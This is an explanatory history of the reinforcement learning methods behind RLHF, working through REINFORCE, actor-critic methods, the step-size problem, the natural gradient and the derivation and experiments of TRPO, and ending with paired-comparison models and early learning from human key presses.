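# From TRPO and PPO to InstructGPT: the early history of the techniques behind RLHF

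## Reinforcement learning before 2015: policies, rewards and the step-size problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems in which people compare samples of a system's output, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system to score higher with that network. Its development drew on two algorithms for improving behaviour in controlled steps, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO, July 2017), and on a June 2017 experiment in which researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. OpenAI began applying RLHF to language models in 2019, and in 2022 it gave the method its now best-known three-stage form with InstructGPT.

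Most of this rests on ideas that researchers already had before 2015, and on one difficulty that they had not got rid of.

### The terms, in one small game

Take a stripped-down version of Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball falls from a wall of bricks towards a paddle at the bottom of the screen. A program controls the paddle. At each tick of the clock it receives a *state* (where the ball, the paddle and the bricks are), picks an *action* (left or right) and gets a *reward*, here 1 when a brick breaks and 0 otherwise. The aim is a high *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

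$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.99, a brick that breaks ten ticks from now adds about 0.90 to the return.

The *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Here it is a neural network, and θ stands for all of its adjustable numbers, or parameters. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of observations and actions. The *value function* V(s) is the average return expected from state s if the program keeps following its current policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

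Suppose the ball is coming down slightly to the left of the paddle. A move to the left breaks a brick 8 times in 10, and a move to the right 4 times in 10 (the ball may still bounce off the side wall). For simplicity, assume the game ends there, so the return is 1 if a brick breaks and 0 otherwise. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 in this state. Left therefore has an advantage of +0.2 and right an advantage of −0.2. The value and the advantages depend on the policy. If the program always went left, the value would be 0.8 and the advantage of left would be zero.

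One more quantity measures how far apart two policies are. The *KL divergence* from an old policy to a new one is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_a \pi_{old}(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{old}(a)}{\pi_{new}(a)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats here because the formula uses the natural logarithm. A change from 50–50 to 60–40 gives 0.02 nats, and a change to 99–1 instead gives 1.6. Swapping the two policies in the formula generally gives a different number, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

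### REINFORCE and the baseline

The program does not know the figures 0.8 and 0.4. All it can do is play and see what happens. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to improve a policy from that alone, with a family of rules that he called REINFORCE. In present-day notation the change to the parameters after an action is

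$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that most rapidly raises the probability of the action just taken. The return R multiplies it, so the update makes an action with a high return much more likely and has no effect when the return is zero (leaving aside the baseline b for now). The step size α, or learning rate, scales how far the parameters move.

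The logarithm is there for a reason. The gradient of ln π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a rare action gets a correspondingly larger push on the few occasions when the program tries it, which makes up for the many pushes that a common action collects. If Q(a) is the expected return after action a, the average push is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)$$

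and the right-hand side is the gradient of the expected return itself. Individual updates may point the wrong way, but on average they point uphill, and the program needs no model of how the ball moves. Williams proved the same for whole episodes with a single reward at the end. He also found that version especially slow, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over every move in the episode.

The baseline b is a number that does not depend on the action chosen. Subtracting it leaves the average update alone, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. What it changes is the noise, and the small game shows by how much. Let the policy be a *softmax*, which turns a score for each action into probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total. With two actions only the difference w between the scores matters, and the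 probability of going left is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Williams's rule for this case is

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(R - b)\,(y - p)$$

where y is 1 if the program went left and 0 if it went right.

Suppose the game also gives 10 points for every play, whatever happens, so that returns are 10 or 11. Starting from p = 0.5 with no baseline, every move to the left pushes w up by 5α or 5.5α, and every move to the right pushes it down by the same amounts. The average push is only 0.1α upwards, and each individual push is at least 50 times as large. With b = 10.6, the value of the state, each push has size 0.2α or 0.3α, and the average is still 0.1α. The program would need about 560 times as many plays to estimate that average equally well without the baseline.

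Williams acknowledged that his theorem gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, but in experiments a running average of past rewards sped up learning and sometimes changed the final policy. If rewards are always positive and the baseline is zero, every action the program tries becomes more likely, so the policy can settle on a worse action.

### Atari games and simulated robots

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced one of the two test beds used in much of the later work, a common interface to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 game console. The program receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and is typically rewarded with the change in score from one frame to the next. The console had over 500 games, all made by people with no stake in how any algorithm performed, and the emulator could run at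 up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times the normal speed. The first learning programs beat trivial policies, such as random play or repeating one action, in only 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, the best policy was not to play, which avoided losing points.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used deep Q-learning to train a network to estimate the return to expect from each joystick action, straight from the pixels. The program then took the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves for exploration. With the same network design and settings for every game, it beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Two years later, deep Q-learning beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that it reached more than 75% of a professional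 player's level in over half of the 49. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

The other test bed is the physics engine MuJoCo (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012). Researchers use it to simulate jointed bodies, such as a one-legged balancer, a running cheetah or a gripper, in contact with the ground or with objects. The state is usually a short list of joint angles, positions and speeds, and an action is a set of torques, one for each motor.

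Deep Q-learning does not suit such bodies, because it chooses by comparing the estimates for all available actions, and torques vary continuously. The program would have to search for the best torques at every time step. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) considers allowing each joint only a few settings. With three settings for each of seven joints, about what a human arm has, there are already 3^7 = 2,187 actions, and fine control needs far more settings. The paper instead keeps the Q-network and adds a second network that outputs the torques directly. A policy gradient also avoids the search. The network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each torque, the program samples each torque from its curve, and REINFORCE applies as before. Williams had worked out the update for this kind of output in 1992.

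### Actor-critic methods, A3C and A2C

A single baseline is crude in a game with many states, because the expected return is higher when the ball is about to hit a brick than when it is about to fall past the paddle. The natural baseline is the value of the current state. An *actor-critic* method trains a network (the critic) to estimate that value alongside the policy (the actor). The return minus the critic's estimate is an estimate of the advantage, so training makes actions that did better than the critic estimated more likely and other actions less likely.

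Such designs go back to the early 1980s. The version that mattered for RLHF came from Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, under the name asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. The program plays a short run of steps, stops, and computes for each state in the run

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

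A k-step return adds the actual rewards for k steps to the critic's estimate of everything after them. A smaller k makes the return less noisy but more dependent on the critic, which may be wrong. The algorithm then uses the same k steps to update both the actor and the critic, which share most of their layers. A small bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the policy, discourages it from settling on one action too early.

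A3C is called asynchronous because sixteen processor threads each play their own copy of the game and update one shared set of parameters without waiting for one another. At any moment the copies are in different situations, so the updates do not all come from the same stretch of play.

The best A3C program averaged 623% on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score, after four days of training on 16 processor cores without a graphics chip. The best Q-learning variant in the comparison averaged 464% after eight days on a graphics chip. The A3C program's median was lower, at 113% against 128%, so its higher average came from very high scores in some of the games. Mnih and colleagues tested only A3C, of their four methods, on MuJoCo because it was the only one that extended easily to continuous actions.

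The asynchrony turned out to be unnecessary. In August 2017, OpenAI released code for A2C, a synchronous version in which every copy of the agent finishes its segment of experience before a single update averages over all of them. A2C performed better than OpenAI's asynchronous versions and made better use of GPUs. The 2017 experiments with human comparisons used A2C for Atari.

### The step-size problem

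The step size α still has to be chosen. In supervised learning, a bad choice wastes time but seldom ruins the run, because an image classifier that takes too large a step still trains on the same labelled photographs afterwards and can recover. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so a bad step also changes what it learns from next. Mnih and colleagues described this feedback loop in 2013. If moving left currently seems best, the next training data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the preference switches to the right, the data switch too. This loop can leave the parameters stuck or make them diverge.

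Deep Q-learning reduced the problem with *experience replay*, which stores past play (a million frames in the 2013 work) and trains on random samples of it. REINFORCE and A3C cannot simply reuse old data in this way, because they are *on-policy*. The derivation above averages over actions drawn from the current policy, so after an update the old data no longer match the policy and the program has to play again. Since each update needs new play, there is a temptation to take large steps to get more out of each batch.

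In the frozen moment from Breakout, a correctly computed update can still make the policy worse. At w = 0, the program is equally likely to go left or right, and the baseline is set to the true value, 0.6. If the program goes right, the worse direction, and happens to break a brick, the return is 1 and the estimated advantage is +0.4. The change in w is then α × 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2α, which makes right more likely. This happens by chance on one play in five.

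| | Before | After, α = 0.5 | After, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | −0.1 | −6 |
| Probability of left | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.0025 |
| Expected return | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence from the old policy (nats) | 0 | 0.00125 | 2.31 |
| Average push on w at the next play, divided by α | 0.1 | 0.0998 | 0.001 |

The small step changes little. The program still goes left on almost half of its plays, going left still does better, and two average updates undo the damage.

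After the large step, the program goes left about once in 400 plays. There is a 78% chance that the next hundred plays will include no move to the left, and without one the data contain almost no evidence that left is better. The average push is now a hundred times smaller. The next move to the left, when it comes, causes another large step. If the move breaks a brick, w rises by about 18 and the program goes left almost always, which is the right policy but reached by luck. If the move fails, as it does one time in five, w falls to about −18, and the program then goes left about once in 66 million plays.

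With only one parameter, a step of 30 is obviously too large. In a network with thousands or millions of parameters, nobody can tell from the size of a step in θ how far the action probabilities will move, and a change made for one state also alters the policy in others. In the table, the large step changes w 60 times as much as the small one but produces more than 1,800 times the KL divergence.

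Policy gradient methods could work before TRPO, but someone had to find suitable settings. When Mnih and colleagues ran A3C on five Atari games with 50 different learning rates, each game had a wide range of rates that worked from every random start. They searched for good settings on six games before running all 57, and a new task may need a new search. A more direct remedy is to limit the change in the policy's behaviour rather than the change in its parameters. OpenAI explained in 2017 that a cap on the KL divergence keeps the new policy from acting radically differently from the old one, because such a change could make performance collapse. Work on the natural policy gradient had begun to measure steps by the change in behaviour more than a decade earlier.

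## Trust region policy optimisation, 2002 to 2015

An ordinary policy gradient update depends on how the programmer scales the parameters. Suppose the program writes θ as 10φ and trains φ instead of θ. The possible policies are the same, but at the same learning rate each update moves θ a hundred times as far, because the gradient with respect to φ is ten times as large and any change in φ changes θ by ten times as much.

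Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, removed most of this dependence by measuring the length of a step with the Fisher information matrix F:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a|s)^T\right], \qquad \Delta\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\eta$$

Here η is the policy's expected return (Kakade used the average reward per step) and 1/λ is the step size. For small steps, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, so the natural gradient is the direction that increases return the most for a given change in behaviour.

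In the two-action Breakout game, F is a single number, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going left. At 50–50 it is 0.25, and the small step of −0.1 in w gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125 nats, as in the table above. After the large step, to w = −6, F and the average push are both a hundred times smaller, so the push divided by F is 0.4 in both places. The natural gradient therefore does not shrink when the program has almost stopped trying an action. However, the program still rarely moves left, so it collects little data about that action.

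Kakade gave an example in which this fading stalls learning with the ordinary gradient. A program moves between two states. Staying in the first earns 1 per step, staying in the second earns 2, and at the start the program spends 80% of its time in the first. The ordinary gradient weights each state by the time spent there, so the program learns to stay in the first state before it learns to stay in the second. Its share of time in the second state fell from 20% to as little as one part in ten million, and the average reward got stuck at 1. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. These runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the plateau. In Tetris, switching to the actions with the highest estimated values improved play quickly and then made it much worse, for reasons Kakade could not explain. The ordinary gradient did poorly, while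 the natural gradient improved play drastically without the later collapse.

Somebody still had to choose λ, and a good direction gives no indication of how far to go along it.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, asked how large a change in the policy can be before improvement is no longer certain. Their answer uses an exact formula for the difference between two policies. Let π be the old policy and π̃ the new one. Then

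$$\eta(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[A_\pi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma A_\pi(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 A_\pi(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

The new policy's return equals the old policy's return plus the advantages, measured under the old policy, that the new policy collects along its own trajectories. The proof uses the fact that an action's advantage is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. When these terms are added up along a trajectory with the proper discounts, every V cancels except the first. This leaves the trajectory's return minus V(s₀), and the average of V(s₀) is the old policy's return.

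The formula cannot be used directly, because the expectation runs over states that the new policy visits, and the program has data only from the old one. The usual way round this is to keep the old policy's states and change only the action probabilities:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s)\,A_\pi(s,a)\,\tilde\pi(a|s)$$

where ρ_π(s) is the discounted number of visits that the old policy makes to state s. This is the surrogate objective. At the old policy it has the same value and the same gradient as the true return, so a small enough step that raises L also raises η.

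The surrogate can be wrong for larger steps, as a two-move game shows. On each of two ticks, the paddle can stay or jump left. One jump, on either tick, puts it in a better position and earns 0.1. Two jumps overshoot the ball and earn −1. The old policy always stays, which earns 0, so a jump on either tick has an advantage of +0.1 under that policy. If a new policy jumps with probability α on each tick, the surrogate gain is 0.2α, but the true gain is 0.2α − 1.2α². The surrogate misses the α² term because it leaves out what happens when a second jump follows the first.

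| Probability of a jump, α | Surrogate gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The two columns agree for small α, and the true gain turns negative once α passes one in six.

Kakade and Langford controlled this error by mixing. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, first finds a policy π′ that usually takes actions with large advantages, then follows it only a fraction α of the time:

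$$\pi_{new}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a|s)$$

For such mixtures they proved a bound which, in the notation used here and slightly loosened, is

$$\eta(\pi_{new}) \ge L_\pi(\pi_{new}) - \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state. The surrogate gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so if π′ is better on average over the states that the old policy visits, some small α is certain to help.

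That α can be very small. If values run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.99 and the average advantage is 0.1, the recommended mixture takes one action in 4,000 from the new policy and guarantees a gain of 0.00125. But the number of rounds before the algorithm stops does not depend on how many states the problem has, and it is at most 7,200 if the search for π′ always comes within 0.1 of the best available average advantage.

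Kakade and Langford also assumed that the program could restart from a spread of states that a designer chose. In a chain of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal, a policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal once, and no rule for combining policies can fix that.

Mixture policies are awkward for neural networks because the program has to store every policy in the blend, which means 1,001 policies after a thousand updates.

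### The TRPO bound

Thirteen years later, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies that choose their actions at random. In place of the mixing weight they put the *total variation* distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Between 50–50 and 60–40 it is 0.1. Now let α be the largest total variation distance between π and π̃ in any state, and ε the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. Written for rewards, the paper's Theorem 1 is

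$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

The proof runs both policies on the same random numbers. Given a random number between 0 and 1, the 50–50 policy goes left if the number is below 0.5 and the 60–40 policy goes left if it is below 0.6, so they take different actions only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens one time in ten. In general, two policies at distance α can be *coupled*, meaning that they share random draws, so that they disagree with probability at most α in each state.

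The coupled policies visit the same states until they first choose different actions. The surrogate counts the advantage of the new policy's action at this first disagreement correctly, because the old policy reached the same state. The two policies move into different states only afterwards. An error in the surrogate therefore requires at least two disagreements, an earlier one that separates the trajectories and a later one whose advantage the surrogate assigns to the wrong state. The probability of two disagreements is of order α², just as the loss in the paddle game came from two jumps.

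The constant comes from adding this up over time. In any state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αε in size, since it differs from zero only through disagreements, and each of these changes the advantage by at most 2ε. The chance of an earlier disagreement by time t is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is at most tα. If there was one, the averages under the two policies can differ by up to 4αε. The total error is then at most

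$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\cdot 4\alpha\epsilon\cdot t\alpha = 4\epsilon\alpha^2\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}t\gamma^t = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a disagreement can occur at any time in the future, and the other accounts for how long its consequences last.

The square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so the bound also holds in the form

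$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C\,D_{KL}^{max}(\pi,\tilde\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

with the KL divergence taken in the state where it is largest. This yields an algorithm with a guarantee. At the old policy the right-hand side equals the true return, and everywhere else it is no higher than the true return. Whatever policy maximises the right-hand side must therefore do at least as well as the old one. If the program repeats this with exact advantages, performance never falls.

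The numbers are another matter. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99,

$$C = \frac{4\times 1\times 0.99}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600$$

A surrogate gain of 0.1 then outweighs the penalty only if the KL divergence is below 0.1/39,600, or about 0.0000025 nats. In the Breakout game, that lets the probability of going left rise from 50% to 50.11%. The experiments used a limit of 0.01, nearly 4,000 times as large. At that limit the penalty is 396, while the surrogate can gain at most 100 if advantages are at most 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that a step of that size improves the policy.

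Sun, Ellis and colleagues (2023) noted in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* that a sharper inequality between the two distances halves the constant, but a factor of two hardly matters here. Without discounting, the constant is infinite, and *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the theoretical trust region then contains only the old policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the bound as a starting point for training language models.

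### Three departures from the theory

Schulman and colleagues listed how their practical algorithm differs from the theorem. First, it has no penalty, because the theoretical coefficient C makes steps far too small and they found it hard to choose a smaller one that worked reliably. Instead, they set a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence and maximised the surrogate within it. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

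Second, the limit applies to the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visited. A limit on the maximum would mean one constraint for every state, most of which the program never sees. A new policy may therefore change a great deal in a rare state as long as it changes little elsewhere:

$$\max_\theta\; L_{\theta_{old}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{old}}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_{old}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\right]\le\delta$$

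Third, the theorem assumes exact advantages, and the program has only noisy estimates from a finite batch of play.

Sun and colleagues pointed to another weakness. The penalty in the theorem grows with the largest advantage, but δ stays fixed throughout training, so a step that is safe when all actions have nearly the same value may be dangerous when one action is disastrous.

Part of the theory can be repaired. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved a bound in which the average divergence takes the place of the maximum:

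$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\left[D_{TV}(s)\right]$$

In this formula ρ_π is scaled so that it adds up to 1, and ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. The divergence now appears to the first power instead of squared, but ε also shrinks as the two policies approach each other. Achiam also showed that the bound still holds with estimation error if the penalty in each state grows by twice the largest error in the advantage estimates there, multiplied by the divergence. Better estimates therefore justify larger steps, although in practice nobody knows the largest error.

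A guarantee for the TRPO step itself follows. The old policy lies inside the trust region and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the chosen policy's surrogate gain cannot be negative. The worst that can happen is then

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This guarantee limits the damage from a step but does not promise an improvement. With the settings of 2015, the limit is loose. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it allows a loss of up to 1,400, while the exact formula for the difference between two policies already rules out a loss of more than ε/(1 − γ) = 100. At γ = 0.99, δ would have to be below about 0.00005 for the new guarantee to add anything. The theory gives good reasons for the shape of the TRPO update, but the case for its step size rests on experiments.

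*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the same bound in an algorithm called CPO, which maximises the surrogate within a trust region while keeping a surrogate for some cost, such as time spent in unsafe places, below a set limit. The paper also gives an upper bound on how far the true cost can exceed the limit after one step. In the tests, a simulated point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. The point and the ant also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, while TRPO, which had no such limit, exceeded it.

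That paper also tested penalties as an alternative to constraints, by training the ant with TRPO and subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward. The ant ran well but incurred huge costs when the multiplier was 1, and it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward when the multiplier was 5.

### The algorithm

Each TRPO update starts with a batch of play by the current policy. The surrogate needs the new policy's average advantage in each state, but the program sampled its actions from the old policy, so it weights each one by the probability ratio:

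$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_{old}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{old}(a|s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the Breakout program moves from 50% to 57% left. Moves to the left get a weight of 1.14 and moves to the right 0.86, and the surrogate gain is 0.5 × 1.14 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.028. The program can work this out for any candidate policy without playing again. (PPO, the successor to TRPO, limits the policy's movement by clipping this ratio.)

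To maximise the surrogate within the trust region, the program replaces the surrogate with a linear approximation and the KL divergence with the quadratic approximation ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The best direction is then the natural gradient, s = F⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the surrogate. Calculating F⁻¹ directly is impractical for a large network. The Atari policy in the paper had 33,500 parameters, so F would have over a billion entries. The *conjugate gradient* method solves Fs = g approximately without constructing F. It only needs the products of F with a series of vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman and colleagues found that ten iterations were enough. Since F serves only to measure distance, they estimated it from a tenth of the data, so all ten products together took about as much computation as one ordinary gradient.

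The quadratic formula also gives the longest permitted step, which is √(2δ/sᵀFs) times s. The older natural gradient method instead fixes λ, so the KL divergence of each update depends on the size of the gradient.

The formula is only an approximation, so the program checks each step with a *line search*. It tries the full step, measures the actual KL divergence and surrogate, and keeps shortening the step until the divergence is within the limit and the surrogate has improved. For example, when the Breakout program is in its bad state, at w = −6, and δ = 0.01, the quadratic formula allows w to rise by 2.85. The true KL divergence of that step is 0.032, more than three times the limit. Halving the step reduces the divergence to 0.004, which is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues reported that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took a step that wrecked the policy.

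The paper also relates TRPO to older methods. Replacing the limit with a fixed λ gives the natural gradient. Measuring distance in the parameters gives the ordinary policy gradient, and removing the limit gives classical policy iteration, which immediately switches to the action that looks best in each state.

TRPO collected data in two ways. In the *single path* scheme, the program plays whole trajectories and estimates the value of each action from the discounted rewards that follow it. This works on a physical robot. In the *vine* scheme, the program first plays some trajectories, then returns to selected states along them and tries several actions from each, about four in the experiments, playing on for a short while after each action. The short runs from one state use the same random numbers, so differences between them reflect the actions and not luck. Vine gives much less noisy comparisons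 between actions, but it needs many more calls to the simulator and works only where the program can return to an arbitrary state.

### Swimming, hopping, walking and Atari

The first tests used three simulated two-dimensional robots in MuJoCo: a swimmer with two motors, a one-legged hopper with three, and a two-legged walker with six. The reward was forward speed minus a tiny penalty for effort. The hopper also received a bonus of 1 for each step it stayed upright, and the walker was penalised for striking the ground hard, to encourage walking rather than hopping. The policy networks were small by later standards, from 364 parameters for the swimmer to 8,206 for the walker. Each of the 200 updates used 50,000 simulated time steps for the swimmer and a million for the hopper. A fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy, served as an easy baseline.

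Schulman and colleagues ran every method five times. Both versions of TRPO solved all four tasks and found the best solutions. Two gradient-free methods that treat the policy as a black box did poorly on the larger problems. The natural gradient with a fixed λ did well on the two easier tasks but failed to get the hopper or the walker to move forward.

That last result is the paper's best evidence for using a KL constraint. The natural gradient program was the same as single-path TRPO except that it used a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a limit on the KL divergence. The researchers tried step sizes a factor of three apart for it and kept the best, while TRPO used the same KL limit, δ = 0.01, for every simulated robot.

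The pole-balancing task was also small enough to test the second departure from the theory, which was to limit the average KL divergence instead of the maximum. A version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. This may not hold for a large network with many rare states, where limiting the maximum took too much computation to test.

In the second set of tests, the researchers trained a network on screen images from the seven Atari games used in the 2013 deep Q-learning work, with the same settings throughout. Each run made 500 updates and took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer.

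| Game | Human expert | Deep Q-learning (2013) | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 1,425 | 860 |
| Breakout | 31 | 168 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | −3 | 20 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q\*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 1,909 | 788 |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 568 | 450 |

Single-path TRPO scored higher than deep Q-learning in four games, though only slightly in Pong and Q\*bert, and far lower in Beam Rider and Breakout. Vine TRPO scored higher than deep Q-learning only in Pong and Q\*bert, by a wide margin in Q\*bert, and used four times as many simulator steps per update as single-path TRPO. A third method, which trained a network to imitate the results of a slow look-ahead search, beat both versions of TRPO in all seven games. Each TRPO score comes from one run, and Schulman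 and colleagues acknowledged that results varied substantially between runs, so the small differences are weak evidence that TRPO was better. They emphasised the method's generality, since they had not designed it for Atari and had also used it to train a simulated body to walk.

Schulman and colleagues presented TRPO at a machine learning conference in Lille in July 2015, describing it as an algorithm that tends to improve steadily with little tuning, despite its departures from the theory. But every update needed a large fresh batch of play and many conjugate gradient steps, and Sun and colleagues list later attempts to approximate the trust region with less computation or to do without it.

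## Learning from human judgements before 2017

All the algorithms described so far need someone to supply the reward. In Atari games, the reward is the score. For the walking robots of 2015, Schulman and colleagues wrote a formula based mostly on forward speed. Many tasks have no such formula, but a person can often still tell which of two attempts is better. Psychologists and statisticians worked out how to turn such judgements into numbers decades before anyone used them in reinforcement learning.

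### Paired comparisons

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that these impressions follow a bell curve around a fixed value. Someone who compares two items picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the two values are close, the picks will be inconsistent, and the proportion of picks each item gets shows how close the values are.

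The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that people prefer it to another item is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score s, the Bradley–Terry model is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

With scores of 3 and 2, the chance that people prefer the first item is e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore don't establish whether any of the items is good, and a set of terrible essays could get the same scores as a set of excellent ones. Doubling the original scores to 6 and 4 does change the prediction, to 88%.

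In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. In the usual logistic version of Elo, a Bradley–Terry difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 rating points.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If people prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference in scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. If they prefer B to C just as often, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, although nobody has compared those two. This saves much labelling, but it assumes that all the judgements fit one scale, and real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

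### A trainer's key presses as rewards

In most early work on teaching programs by feedback, a person watched the program and pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad, rather than making comparisons. The easiest way to use the key presses was to treat them as rewards. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) did this with a simulated artificial arm. The program read muscle signals recorded from an able-bodied volunteer and moved the elbow and wrist. The trainer saw the target posture drawn over the actual one and could give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. After less than ten minutes of the trainer's time, the arm held the target angles for most of a test that used muscle signals from a different day.

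Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, but people do not think about the sum when they give praise. Suppose a trainer praises a dog for every step towards the door and ignores its steps away from it. The dog then gets the most praise by pacing back and forth without ever reaching the door.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided this problem by not adding up future rewards. They argued that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences, so a key press is a label on what the program has just done. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's response to each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted response. When actions come faster than people can react, TAMER spreads the credit for each press over recent actions. In one task, the program acted about every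 150 milliseconds, and TAMER divided the credit among actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press.

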